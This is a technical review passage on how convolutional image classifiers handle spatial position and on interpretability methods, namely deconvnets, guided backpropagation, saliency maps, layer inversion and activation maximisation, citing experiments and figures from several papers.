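The researchers first trained the network on ImageNet photographs rotated by 90 degrees, and the bands became vertical. The bands' direction must therefore come from the photographs, not from a bug or numerical quirk that always favours rows. Height in the picture evidently carries information that horizontal position does not.

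Removing global average pooling made the bands disappear. The fully connected layer then received all 49 positions of the final 7-by-7 map separately, which increased its weights from about 0.5 million to 25 million, and the network overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training images too closely. Lin and colleagues had proposed global averaging partly to avoid this. The extra weights or the overfitting could therefore also have affected the kernels.

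Petrov and colleagues then averaged each row of the final map but kept the seven rows separate. The fully connected layer could now use vertical position directly. It needed seven times as many weights as it would after averaging the whole map, compared with 49 times as many if every position were kept. The bands vanished from the last convolutional layer, but the layer before it still had clear ones, which surprised the researchers.

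The researchers repeated two of the tests by training InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 from scratch. Rotating the images rotated the bands in all three networks. Removing the final pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but VGG19's weights changed little and kept their bands. This might be because VGG19 has several fully connected layers after its convolutions while the other two have one, but the experiments did not test this.

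Petrov and colleagues hypothesize that the bands are "a learned way to preserve spatial information" that pooling would otherwise remove. In an invented example of one way this could work, a column of seven positions has a single response of 1, and a three-row kernel has a single non-zero weight, a 1 in its top row. The kernel copies the response one row down. If the response is in any of the first six rows, the output averages 1/7. If it is in the bottom row, the copy falls outside the column and the output averages 0. The output's average therefore shows whether the response was in the bottom row, while the original column's average is 1/7 wherever the response is.

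The rotation and removal tests show that global average pooling contributes to banding in most of the architectures tested. The tests fit the hypothesis but don't measure what the bands do. A more direct test would smooth out the bands in a trained network and measure whether the network loses information about vertical position. The researchers also leave open whether banding helps. If the network could pass information about position to the classifier more efficiently, its channels might be free to represent other relationships between features.

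### Position in ordinary trained networks

The copying example depends on the border of the map. Convolution treats all positions alike, so without a border a network would have no information about where in the image a feature lies. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested how much position information trained networks contain and whether it comes from the border of zeros around each map.

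Researchers froze the weights of VGG16 and ResNet-152, both trained on ImageNet, and trained a small readout, a single 3-by-3 convolution, to turn the networks' feature maps into a picture that brightens steadily from one side to the other. This target is the same for every photograph, so the readout can produce it only if the maps contain position information. The score is the rank correlation between output and target, where 1 is a perfect match. The readout scored 0.01 when applied directly to the photographs, 0.74 with VGG16's maps, and 0.93 with ResNet-152's. The networks' scores were as high or higher on plain black images, so the readout was not relying on where objects usually appear.

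Position was easier to read from deeper layers, even though they come after more pooling. When position was read from one block of VGG16 at a time, the scores rose from 0.10 in the first block to 0.34, 0.47, 0.61 and 0.66 in the next four. The last two blocks have the same number of channels, so extra channels can't explain the final increase. A likely reason is that each layer spreads the influence of the border further inwards, and pooling speeds this up.

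Removing the zero padding from the trained VGG16 lowered its score from 0.74 to 0.38. This suggests that padding is a major source of position information, although the network was not trained on unpadded maps, so removing the padding may have disrupted it in other ways. The researchers also trained VGG16 from scratch to label every pixel. Its overlap with the correct labels was 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without.

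The border does not have to be filled with zeros, though. In the later experiment with small photographs in a black grid, Islam and colleagues got equally accurate results with reflected or copied values.

Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, examined the last layers of trained classifiers. They cut 200 objects out of photographs and pasted each one onto a white background at every possible position, which produced 6.5 million images. In ResNet-50, the output of the last layer stayed very similar when a large object moved away from the top left corner, with an average cosine similarity of 0.945. But a linear classifier could use the same output to tell whether the object was on the left or the right with 99.2% accuracy, so high similarity doesn't mean that position information is gone, even though ResNet-50 applies global average pooling just before that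 layer. The test was fairly easy, because each classifier dealt with a single object and had usually seen it a pixel or so away during training.

Horizontal shifts changed the outputs less than vertical ones. Lee and colleagues suspected that the usual practice of randomly mirroring training images was the cause, but AlexNet showed the same bias when they trained it briefly without mirroring. The asymmetry resembles weight banding, but the bands can't be its only cause, because it also occurs in AlexNet, which has none. Petrov and colleagues' rotation test suggests that the photographs themselves are a plausible cause.

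Lee and colleagues also added and subtracted activations to test whether the network preserves the arrangement of several objects. In one case, they computed AlexNet's activations for a picture of three strawberries, subtracted those for a picture of the upper two, and used a separately trained network to turn the result back into an image. With activations from the first fully connected layer, the image correctly showed one strawberry in the lower left. With activations from the next two layers, another strawberry appeared in the lower right, where neither picture had one.

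This suggests that AlexNet's max pooling leaves enough information to place objects separately, and that the later fully connected layers make that information harder to recover. Some of the errors may come from the network that generated the images, since it wasn't trained on sums or differences of activations. AlexNet has no global average pooling, so the result doesn't extend to networks that have it.

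### Small shifts and the pooling grid

A network can contain position information and still give the same answer when an object moves. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) tested how global average pooling affects a network's answers when images are shifted. They kept VGG16's trained convolutional layers and trained new final layers to sort photographs into 160 ImageNet categories. When the new layers were fully connected and received every position of the last map, shifting the images by up to 50 pixels lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points on average. With global average pooling and one fully connected layer, the drop was 6 points, and averaging the maps after every max-pooling layer reduced it to 5.

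The averaged versions also have far fewer weights to train, which could contribute to the difference. But another version, which included the extra layers' outputs without averaging them over all positions, had slightly more weights than the original and also lost 9 points. This makes the direct use of position a more likely cause than the number of weights.

Part of the remaining loss comes from the fixed grid of pooling windows. Max pooling over non-overlapping pairs turns the map (0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0) into (3, 1, 0), which has an average of 1.33. If the map shifts by one place to (0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0), the 3 and the 1 fall into the same window, the result is (0, 3, 0) and the average drops to 1. If it shifts by two places, they fall into separate windows again and the average returns to 1.33. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found the same cycle in the accuracy of a small network trained on handwritten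 digits. With pooling windows 2, 3 or 4 pixels wide, accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the width.

Max pooling can thus make a network more stable under some shifts and less stable under others, as *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) also notes. BlurPool, an established remedy, blurs each map before sampling it, so that a response moves gradually from one window to the next. Lee and colleagues found that BlurPool removed or greatly weakened the grid-like fluctuations seen in standard networks, but hardly changed the networks' responses to large shifts.

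Training can also make a network more tolerant of shifts without changing its pooling. Islam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with an added penalty for differences between the channel averages of two crops of the same photograph. They measured how often the network's prediction stayed the same after a random shift of up to 8 pixels. On CIFAR-100 this rose from 70.1% to 85.6% with no loss of accuracy, while BlurPool reached 78.2%. On ImageNet the standard network was already at 89.5%, and the two methods raised it only to 90.2% and 90.5%. The researchers suggest that training on a large dataset already gives a network some tolerance to shifts.

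## Projecting deep activations back onto the image

The probes in the last section show that deep layers contain information about position, but they don't show which pattern in a photograph made a particular unit respond. Zeiler and Fergus looked for that pattern by running a trained network backwards, from a single activation in a deep layer to the pixels. They called the backward version a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. It needs no training because it reuses the original network's weights.

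### Unpool, rectify, filter

The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass of one photograph. During this pass, the researchers record the switches, the positions of the maxima in all the max-pooling windows. They then choose one activation, set every other activation in its layer to zero, and repeat three steps for each layer on the way down:

1. Unpool: put each pooled value back at the position its switch records, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
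2. Rectify: set negative values to zero, because a feature map that has gone through a ReLU contains none.
3. Filter: for each remaining value, stamp a copy of the unit's kernel onto the maps below, multiplied by that value, and add up the copies where they overlap. Sliding a kernel flipped vertically and horizontally across the map gives the same result.

The maps (3, 1, 0, 2) and (1, 3, 2, 0) both pool to (3, 2) but have different switches. Suppose the chosen activation is the 3, so the 2 is set to zero. The first map's switches turn (3, 0) into (3, 0, 0, 0), and the second map's turn it into (0, 3, 0, 0). Stamping the kernel (−1, 2, −1) then gives (6, −3, 0, 0) and (−3, 6, −3, 0), which the next rectification turns into (6, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0, 0). The results differ only because of the switches, since the activation and the weights are the same in both cases.

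Zeiler and Fergus wrote that switch settings are "peculiar to a given input image" and that the projection therefore resembles a small piece of that image. A sharp projection of a dog's face combines information from the network's weights with information from the switches, which are specific to the photograph, and a viewer can't tell from the projection alone how much each contributes.

For each feature map, the researchers took the nine strongest activations across a set of test photographs, projected each one back onto the image, and showed the projections beside the matching image patches. The projections showed corners and combinations of edges and colours in layer 2, textures such as meshes in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects in varying poses in layer 5. For one layer-5 map, the projections all highlighted the grass in the background, although the nine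 patches seemed to have little in common.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the projections to improve AlexNet. Its second-layer projections contained artefacts, which they traced to the large stride of 4 in the first layer. They reduced that stride to 2 and the kernel width from 11 pixels to 7, which removed the artefacts and raised accuracy.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" checks its projections by sliding a grey square over a photograph and measuring the total activity of the layer-5 map that responded most strongly to the uncovered image. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection. This is good evidence that the projection shows the right region, but the square is too coarse to test which edges inside the region mattered. In one photograph of a car, the strongest layer-5 map responded to text on the bodywork, while the score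 for the correct category depended most on the wheel. A projection of the strongest activation can therefore miss the part of the image that matters most for the classification.

### Average pooling and random switches

Average pooling doesn't select maxima, so it has no switches. In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) projected third-layer feature maps for a picture of a horse back to the pixels. With max pooling the result contained many of the horse's edges, but with average pooling it had "no discernible structure". Yet the networks had similar error rates on CIFAR-10, 19.40% with max pooling and 19.24% with average pooling. A projection without structure is therefore not evidence that a network has failed to learn useful features.

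The same paper compares ways of choosing the switches. Stochastic pooling, the method it introduces, picks one entry from each window at random, with probability proportional to its size. From the window 3, 4, 0, 0 it picks the 3 with probability 3/7 and the 4 with probability 4/7. Projections through these switches looked like the max-pooling projection with small local distortions. When the researchers instead chose switches uniformly at random, almost all the structure disappeared, especially when they did this in the lower layers. They show this for only one image, but it suggests that most of the visible structure in a projection comes from the switches.

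### A network without pooling

If the loss of position in pooling were the only obstacle, projection should work without switches in a network that has no pooling. Springenberg and colleagues could test this on their all-convolutional ImageNet network. Because this network has no switches, the deconvnet's picture of a unit depends only on the weights, not on any photograph.

The method produced a clear pattern for each unit in the first three layers, but it failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for higher layers. Pooling can't explain this failure, which Springenberg and colleagues attribute to learned invariance, where a higher unit responds to many different patterns, so no single image represents what excites it.

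An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a unit responds to an edge between two neighbouring pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, regardless of which is brighter. It adds the outputs of two earlier units with the kernels (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each followed by a ReLU, so its activation is |*x*₁ − *x*₂|. A deconvnet projects both kernels onto the same two pixels, where they cancel to (0, 0). The resulting image is blank, even though the unit detects edges correctly and the network has no pooling. In a photograph where the left pixel is brighter, only the earlier unit with the kernel (1, −1) is active. Projecting back through only that unit gives (1, −1), which is correct for this photograph but leaves out the opposite edge.

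Springenberg and colleagues' method, guided backpropagation, records which ReLUs had positive inputs during the forward pass. This record, called the ReLU mask, replaces the switches. During the backward pass, the method lets the signal through only at those ReLUs and, like the deconvnet, blocks negative signals. It produced sharp pictures even for the last layers of the network without pooling.

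To compare the methods directly, the researchers replaced the strides in the trained network with 2-by-2 max pooling, which gave them switches to use or ignore. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without the switches, but the deconvnet failed completely without them. The researchers point out that the deconvnet may have been at a disadvantage because the network had not been trained with this pooling. In a standard network trained with max pooling, guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet.

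A deep unit can lack a clear picture of its own because of what it has learned, and removing the pooling layers doesn't fix that. A sharp picture requires switches or ReLU masks from a particular photograph, so it shows only one of the cases to which the unit responds.

### Three rules for passing a ReLU

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows that the deconvnet differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLU. Both handle convolution the same way, and at max pooling both send the signal back to the position of the maximum. The same paper uses plain backpropagation to make saliency maps, which show how much a small change to each pixel would change a score, such as the one the network gives a category.

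In the table, four ReLUs receive the inputs 2, −1, 3 and −2 in the forward pass, and the signals 0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.6 from above in the backward pass.

| Method | The signal passes if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (true gradient) | The forward input was positive | 0.5, 0, −0.3, 0 |
| Deconvnet | The backward signal is positive | 0.5, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | Both are positive | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |

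Only the first rule gives a true derivative, but the other two usually give much cleaner pictures. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) tried to explain why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They analysed a small network with random weights, consisting of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that outputs category scores. Because this network is untrained, a recognisable picture obtained from it can't show learned features.

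Their first theorem states that guided backpropagation in this network approximately reproduces the input image, whichever category score it starts from, if there are enough filters. The argument looks at one image patch *y* and the random filters *w* that respond positively to it. Each of these filters points partly in the direction of *y* and partly in some other direction. The other directions are random and cancel in the average, so only the direction of *y* is left. If the weights are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation *c*, then

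$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot y>0)\,\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 if the filter's response is positive and 0 otherwise. With the four filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the patch (1, 0), the first two respond positively and add up to (2, 0), which is the patch times two. The patch (1, 0.5) activates the same two filters and also gives (2, 0), which is only roughly right. More filters would make the match closer.

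Guided backpropagation sets negative signals from above to zero and multiplies each active filter by the resulting signal. The multipliers are never negative, so the average keeps the direction of *y*. A saliency map also uses only the active filters, but its multipliers are positive as often as negative and cancel out. A deconvnet has non-negative multipliers but includes the inactive filters, and the active and inactive filters together average to zero. Nie and colleagues' second theorem states that these last two methods produce random noise in this network.

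### Why max pooling changes the deconvnet

Adding a max-pooling layer after the ReLU makes the deconvnet behave like guided backpropagation. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the maximum in a pooling window is positive unless every response is zero. If the four responses in a 2-by-2 window were independent and each had an even chance of being positive, the maximum would be positive in 15 windows out of 16. The switches therefore nearly always point to active filters, and the deconvnet projects those filters onto the image even though it doesn't use the ReLU mask.

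The match is imperfect because some windows contain only zeros, and because max pooling drops positive responses that are not the largest in their window. Nie and colleagues suggest this mismatch could explain the odd, texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures.

One test of the theory used a photograph of a tabby cat and a random network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the deconvnet and the saliency map produced noise. With max pooling added, the deconvnet produced a recognisable cat too. In VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced the fine details of the photograph.

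This effect depends on small kernels, because fewer filters are needed to reproduce a small patch. A fully connected network, where each filter covers the whole image, gave a worse result even with 70,000 hidden units and a shrunken photograph than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

The theory weakens the evidence for learned invariance from the failure in the higher layers of the network without pooling, because a deconvnet without switches also fails in a random network, which has no learned invariance. The two explanations are compatible, though. In the edge example, the unit's two patterns correspond to two different sets of active ReLUs, and a method that ignores the ReLU mask cannot distinguish between them.

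### How much of the picture comes from the unit

The theorem assumes random weights, so it doesn't apply directly to trained networks. Guided backpropagation on a trained VGG-16 produces an image that keeps the edges of the photographed object but loses much of the background. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. Trained filters respond to a limited range of patterns, such as edges in the first layer, and patches that activate none of them don't appear in the result.

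To find out which layers remove the background, researchers loaded the trained weights only up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. Each additional block of trained convolutions removed more of the background from the picture. Also loading trained weights into the fully connected layers, which turn the features into category scores, made almost no difference. The picture therefore depends on the learned convolutional weights but very little on the network's classification decision.

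Other tests support this. Across 10,000 photographs, switching from one category score to another changed saliency maps far more than deconvnet or guided backpropagation pictures. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The saliency map changed considerably, while the other two kinds of picture barely changed.

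The most direct test of whether these projections describe individual units is in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016). Using AlexNet, Mahendran and Vedaldi fixed the switches and ReLU masks from one photograph and changed only the starting point, from the most active unit to another unit chosen at random, then to a random positive mixture of all units. The pictures barely differed, particularly for the last layer. They concluded that the methods give "poor direct characterizations of neurons". Much of what a projection seems to show about a unit comes from first selecting photographs that excite it strongly.

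In their test, saliency maps barely changed either. This seems to conflict with Nie and colleagues' measurements, but two noisy maps can differ at almost every pixel, and so be numerically far apart, while still highlighting the same object. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that saliency maps pick out the foreground object, but choosing a different category's unit doesn't move the highlight to a different object.

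They also compared eight backward networks, half of which put each pooled value in the centre of its window instead of at its switch. This made the pictures only slightly less clear. With guided backpropagation's combined ReLU rule, the object remained easy to recognise without switches, as in Springenberg and colleagues' network. The photograph's structure can enter the picture through ReLU masks as well as through max-pooling positions.

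The grass example is harder to dismiss because the projections left out the foreground objects. To show that the grass was specific to that feature map, researchers would have to project other layer-5 units from the same patches and get something other than grass.

### Why the starting unit matters so little

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) gives a mathematical reason for this insensitivity. A backward pass multiplies the starting signal by one matrix per layer, and several of the modified rules keep only non-negative entries in these matrices. A long product of such matrices approaches rank 1, so all starting signals converge to the same pattern and differ only in strength. For example, repeated multiplication by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), (5, 4) and (14, 13), and (0, 1) into (1, 2), (4, 5) and (13, 14). The two starting signals are perpendicular, but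 after three steps they are almost parallel.

The paper reports this convergence in VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for every modified method it analysed except DeepLIFT. It also reports that seven methods, including the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, fail a check in which researchers replace trained weights with random ones and see whether the picture changes.

Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals but keeps negative weights, so the argument about non-negative matrices doesn't cover it. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer an explanation that does. They extend Nie and colleagues' theorem to several other backward rules and show that the weights need not be normally distributed, as long as no direction is more likely than another. In their VGG-16 experiments, weights drawn from a ring, which favours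 no direction, reproduced the photograph about as well as normally distributed weights. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favour the diagonals, did much worse and distorted the colours.

The pictures are insensitive to random weights in the upper layers, but some other changes there do affect them. When Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in those layers to zero, much of the content disappeared.

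Zheng and colleagues propose a more modest use for such pictures: tracking which parts of the image influence the activations at each depth. For a photograph of a bird, they compared a backward pass started from a middle layer's activations with one that carried the signal down from the output. The branches in the background were visible in the first picture but not the second, and colour was missing from both. The network had apparently dropped colour in its lower layers and the branches in its higher ones. This helps show what the layers discard, but not how any one unit combines the features below it.

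### Inverting a whole layer

Another approach drops the single unit and tries to rebuild the photograph from all the activations in a layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, did this by optimisation. The method adjusts the pixels of an image until the network's activations match those of the original photograph, while a second term penalises images that look unnatural:

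$$\min_{x}\;\lVert \Phi(x)-\Phi(x_0)\rVert^2+\lambda R(x)$$

Here Φ(*x*₀) is the layer's output for the original photograph, *R* is the penalty, and λ is its weight. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) instead trains a second network to turn activations into images. Training takes many examples, but the trained network then needs only one pass per image. The paper distinguishes this network from the deconvnet, which receives the positions of maxima in earlier layers as well as the deep activations.

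Whole-layer inversion is therefore a fairer test of what a deep layer retains, though it has the same limits as any decoder. A good reconstruction may also include plausible detail that comes from the penalty or the decoder's training rather than from the layer. Neither method separates the contributions of individual channels.

### Adjoint inversion

Shu (2026) tries to make that separation in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*. The method sends one channel's feature map backwards using the network's true derivatives, without the extra ReLU of guided backpropagation. The raw result is the gradient of half the sum of the channel's squared activations. It is weak and noisy, partly because reversing a stride leaves gaps between the values.

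Shu therefore corrects the signal wherever it passes from one stage of the network to the previous one, and again at the pixels. Each correction subtracts a map's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies one learned scale and one learned offset to the whole map. The corrections contain no kernels, so the spatial pattern must come from the network's own derivatives. Training adjusts only the scales and offsets so that a weighted sum of the channel pictures reproduces the photograph. Each channel's weight is its share of the total average activation.

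The table compares reconstructions from the deepest stage of ResNet-50 by structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. CUB-200 contains photographs of birds, and Pets contains photographs of cats and dogs.

| Method | ImageNet | CUB-200 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu's corrected inversion | 0.417 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Learned decoder | 0.159 | 0.435 | 0.435 |
| Optimisation | 0.075 | 0.105 | 0.132 |
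| Uncorrected gradient | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.035 |

The corrected inversion had the highest structural similarity on ImageNet and CUB-200 for all four networks tested, but the learned decoder scored highest on Pets for the other three. The scores also depend on the set-up. In another experiment in the paper, the uncorrected gradient scored 0.119 on Pets with the same network. On CIFAR-100 images enlarged to 224 pixels, the decoder scored 0.603 for ResNet-18 and Shu's method scored 0.329. When the same reconstructions were shrunk to the original 32 pixels, the decoder scored 0.275 and Shu's method scored 0.444.

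The comparison is also uneven in a more basic way, because the decoder and the optimisation method receive only the deepest activations, while Shu's backward pass uses derivatives calculated for the photograph at every layer, including ReLU masks and max-pooling switches wherever the network has them. Fine detail in the reconstruction may come from the early layers, so a high score doesn't show that the deepest stage retains that detail.

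### Whole scenes in single channels

Shu's main finding is that a picture made from a single deep channel still contains the whole scene. The pictures differ in texture, colour and emphasis, but the object, background and layout remain visible in strong and weak channels alike. To measure how much the pictures overlap, Shu took all the channel pictures for one photograph and calculated the share of their energy that lies along a single common picture. The share was 77.4% for ConvNeXt-Base on CUB-200 and 95.9% for ResNet-50 on Pets. In artificial comparison data, such as pictures with shuffled pixels, it was at most 15.2% and 19.7%, respectively.

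All four networks end in global average pooling and a linear layer, so a category's score is a weighted sum of channel averages, with both positive and negative weights. Shu then added up the channel pictures using the same weights. The sum of the positively weighted pictures showed both foreground and background, as did the sum of the negatively weighted ones, but the total concentrated on the foreground. For ConvNeXt-Base on CUB-200, the bird contained 42.5% of the energy in each partial sum and 72.2% in the total.

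In an invented case with one background pixel and one object pixel, a positively weighted channel gives (5, 6) and a negatively weighted one gives (5, 4). Their difference is (0, 2), so the shared background cancels and only the object remains. Shu calls this destructive interference and writes each channel picture *V*ᵢ as a multiple *C*ᵢ of a shared scene *B* plus a remainder δᵢ. With classifier weights *w*ᵢ, the sum is

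$$\sum_i w_i V_i = B\sum_i w_i C_i+\sum_i w_i\delta_i$$

The first term vanishes when the weighted coefficients cancel. If this account is right, you can't see how the classifier separates object from background by looking at deep channels one at a time, because the separation happens in the signed sum.

### Does the image-recovery objection apply?

Nie and colleagues' theorem blames the backward ReLU, which Shu's method doesn't use. However, the method starts from the channel's own activations, and after a ReLU these are never negative. That restores the missing ingredient. In a random layer, weighting each filter by its own response to a patch *y* gives, on average,

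$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(w\cdot y,\,0)\,w\big]=\frac{c^2}{2}\,y$$

which is again the input. Zheng and colleagues found the same tendency in VGG-16: using a layer's activations as the signal reproduced the photograph better than any of the modified rules did, and better with random weights than with trained ones. So the objection still applies, although for a different reason.

Another concern is that Shu's training favours channel pictures that contain the whole scene, because each step samples eight channels and optimises the corrections to reproduce the entire photograph. The paper's controls partly address this. With untrained corrections, the energy was spread almost as widely over the image, but structural similarity on CUB-200 fell from 0.378 to 0.014. Random scales and offsets gave 0.015. Training the corrections is therefore necessary for the resemblance to the photograph, but not for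 the wide spread. Adding a mild penalty for widely spread energy concentrated the channel pictures and raised the similarity to 0.472, so how much of the scene a channel appears to contain depends partly on the training objective.

None of the controls randomises the weights of the network under study. Someone could retrain the corrections on a network with random weights and project its single channels back onto the image. If those pictures also showed whole scenes, the finding would come from the method, not from what the network has learned. Until this is tested, it would be risky to read "a deep channel retains the whole scene" as a claim about the channel's own activations, because the pictures are made with information from every layer.

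The foreground effect is harder to explain as image recovery, because training the corrections doesn't involve the classifier's weights. The effect fits Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding that ordinary gradients pick out foreground objects. But Shu used the weights of the category that the network predicted. Trying another category's weights as well could show whether the effect depends on the category or just on the most prominent object. Shu found no such effect in a vision transformer, which processes image patches with attention instead of convolutions, but tested only one, on Pets.

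### Removing the channels

Shu also tested the pictures against the network's output by using them to choose which channels to remove. Shu marked the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat, ranked the channels by the share of their picture's energy that fell on the tail, and used that ranking for every Birman test image. The table gives the average probability that the network assigned to "Birman" after Shu set some of the channels to zero.

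| Channels removed | Tail channels first | Random order | Tail channels last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The ranking contains information about which channels matter for this category, and it carries over from one photograph to others. The experiment doesn't show whether the inversion was necessary, because Shu compared the ranking with random and reversed orders but not with a ranking based on the channels' ordinary feature maps, which also show how strongly each channel responds near the tail. The experiment also covers only one region of one category, and a drop in the "Birman" score doesn't establish that the removed channels represent tails specifically.

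Removing pixels gave a similar result. Shu deleted pixels in the order suggested by the signed sum and averaged the score over the whole process, so a lower average means the score dropped faster. On CUB-200 the average was 0.164, compared with 0.409 for the best of three standard heat-map methods. Zheng and colleagues' analysis suggests some caution in interpreting this result, because pixels that stand out in an image-recovering picture tend to feed many active units. Deleting them can disrupt the network's decision even if the picture contains little information about how the network reached it.

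## Images that strongly excite a deep unit

A projection starts from one photograph, and much of what it shows comes from that photograph rather than the unit. To learn what a unit prefers in general, researchers collect or synthesise images that excite it strongly.

### Collecting and synthesising

To find these images, researchers run a large dataset through the network, rank the photographs by the unit's activation and look at the top few. These photographs are easy to recognise, but they also show the rest of the scene. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of dog eyes, which nearly always appear with dog faces. The top photographs may therefore not reveal whether a unit requires the whole face or only an eye.

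Synthesis, or activation maximisation, usually starts from random noise. Backpropagation gives the rate at which the unit's activation changes with each pixel. An algorithm then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this for hundreds of steps. *SALVE* (2025) uses a typical objective:

$$\max_{x}\;\phi(x)-\lambda_{2}\lVert x\rVert_2^2-\lambda_{TV}\,TV(x)$$

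Here φ(*x*) is the activation for image *x*. The second term penalises large pixel values. The third penalises total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels.

If a unit computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ from two pixels, its activation without penalties grows without limit as *x*₁ rises and *x*₂ falls. With an L2 penalty of weight λ₂ = 0.5, the best image is (1, −1). Adding the penalty 0.5 × |*x*₁ − *x*₂|, which is meant to suppress noise, changes the best image to (0.5, −0.5) and so also weakens a real edge.

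Another reason deep units need such penalties is that there are so many possible images that unconstrained ascent finds ones that excite the unit but look like nothing recognisable, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) point out in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. Researchers also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random during the ascent, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes remain. Each of these methods favours certain images, so the finished picture reflects these choices as well as the unit.

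The image also depends on whether it is optimized for the unit's activation at one position or for its average activation over the whole feature map. Maximizing the average favors repeating the pattern across the image, which tends to produce a texture. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) describe a unit in VGG-19 that responds to a circular pattern at the top right with rays pointing to the bottom left. When they optimized for the pattern across the whole image, the result looked like a field of oriented edges without the circular pattern.

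### What a single image leaves out

Gradient ascent on the edge unit |*x*₁ − *x*₂| from the last section finds either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), depending on where it starts. A unit that detects only one of these edges could produce the same image, and neither image shows the two earlier units whose outputs the edge unit adds.

Cells in the visual cortex pose the same problem. A simple cell responds most to stripes at a certain angle and phase (the position of the light and dark bands). A complex cell also prefers a certain angle but responds to any phase. In a classic model, it does this by pooling over simple cells with different phases. Cadena and colleagues used a version with imperfect pooling, whose response stayed above 80% of its maximum at every phase. One phase still excited it slightly more than the rest, and four of six ascents ended at that phase, producing an image that could just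 as well have come from a simple cell.

A single image also can't show whether features interact in the statistical sense, because the car unit's best image contains both a window and a wheel whether or not their effects add up.

### Several images for one unit

Cadena and colleagues therefore optimised a batch of images together, rewarding differences between them:

$$\sum_i y(x_i)+\alpha\sum_i\log P(x_i)+\lambda\min_{i\neq j} d(x_i,x_j)$$

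Here, *y* is the activation, *P* is the probability that a separate model of natural images assigns to each image, and *d* is the distance between the images' activations in the preceding layer. The objective uses the smallest distance because a batch can have a large average distance even if half its images are identical. For each unit, the researchers chose the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum.

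In one layer of VGG-19's third block, this increased the smallest distance by a factor of 2 to 100. One unit responded strongly to a dark grid with its lines in any position and at any angle. Another responded strongly only to images with a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field, but the shape could vary in size and colour.

Units in a copy of VGG-19 with random weights were much less tolerant. The copy has the same pooling layers, so much of the tolerance must come from training, not from pooling alone. The early layers of ResNet-50 had far fewer units that ignored phase, but ResNet-50 differs from VGG-19 in too many ways for this comparison to identify the cause.

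A deeper unit can respond to several kinds of image that look entirely different, which Nguyen and colleagues call its facets. To find the facets of an output unit in a variant of AlexNet, they grouped about 1,300 training photographs of its category into ten clusters, based on the activations the photographs produced in a late layer. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started gradient ascent from that blurry average instead of from noise. This produced separate images of red, yellow and green peppers for the "bell pepper" unit, and images of rows of produce and of a shopfront for the "grocery store" unit.

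To find the different kinds of image, or facets, that each hidden unit responds to, researchers clustered the 1,000 validation images that excited it most. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in later layers also in the number and kind of objects. A visualization of one unit in the first fully connected layer looked like a turtle merged with a scuba diver. The photographs that most excited this unit also included whales and sharks, so it may represent "something underwater", or the clusters may have mixed several facets. Applying a deconvnet did not show which explanation was correct.

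The method can also miss facets. The researchers chose the number of clusters by hand, and ascents from very different starting images sometimes produced the same image. For one unit, averages resembling a photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog. Getting one image from several starting images is therefore only weak evidence that the unit has one facet.

### Curvature around the best image

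Another way to look for alternatives is to measure how quickly the activation falls when the best image changes slightly. At a smooth maximum *x*\*, a small change *d* gives

$$f(x^*+d)\approx f(x^*)+\tfrac12\,d^{\mathsf T}H\,d$$

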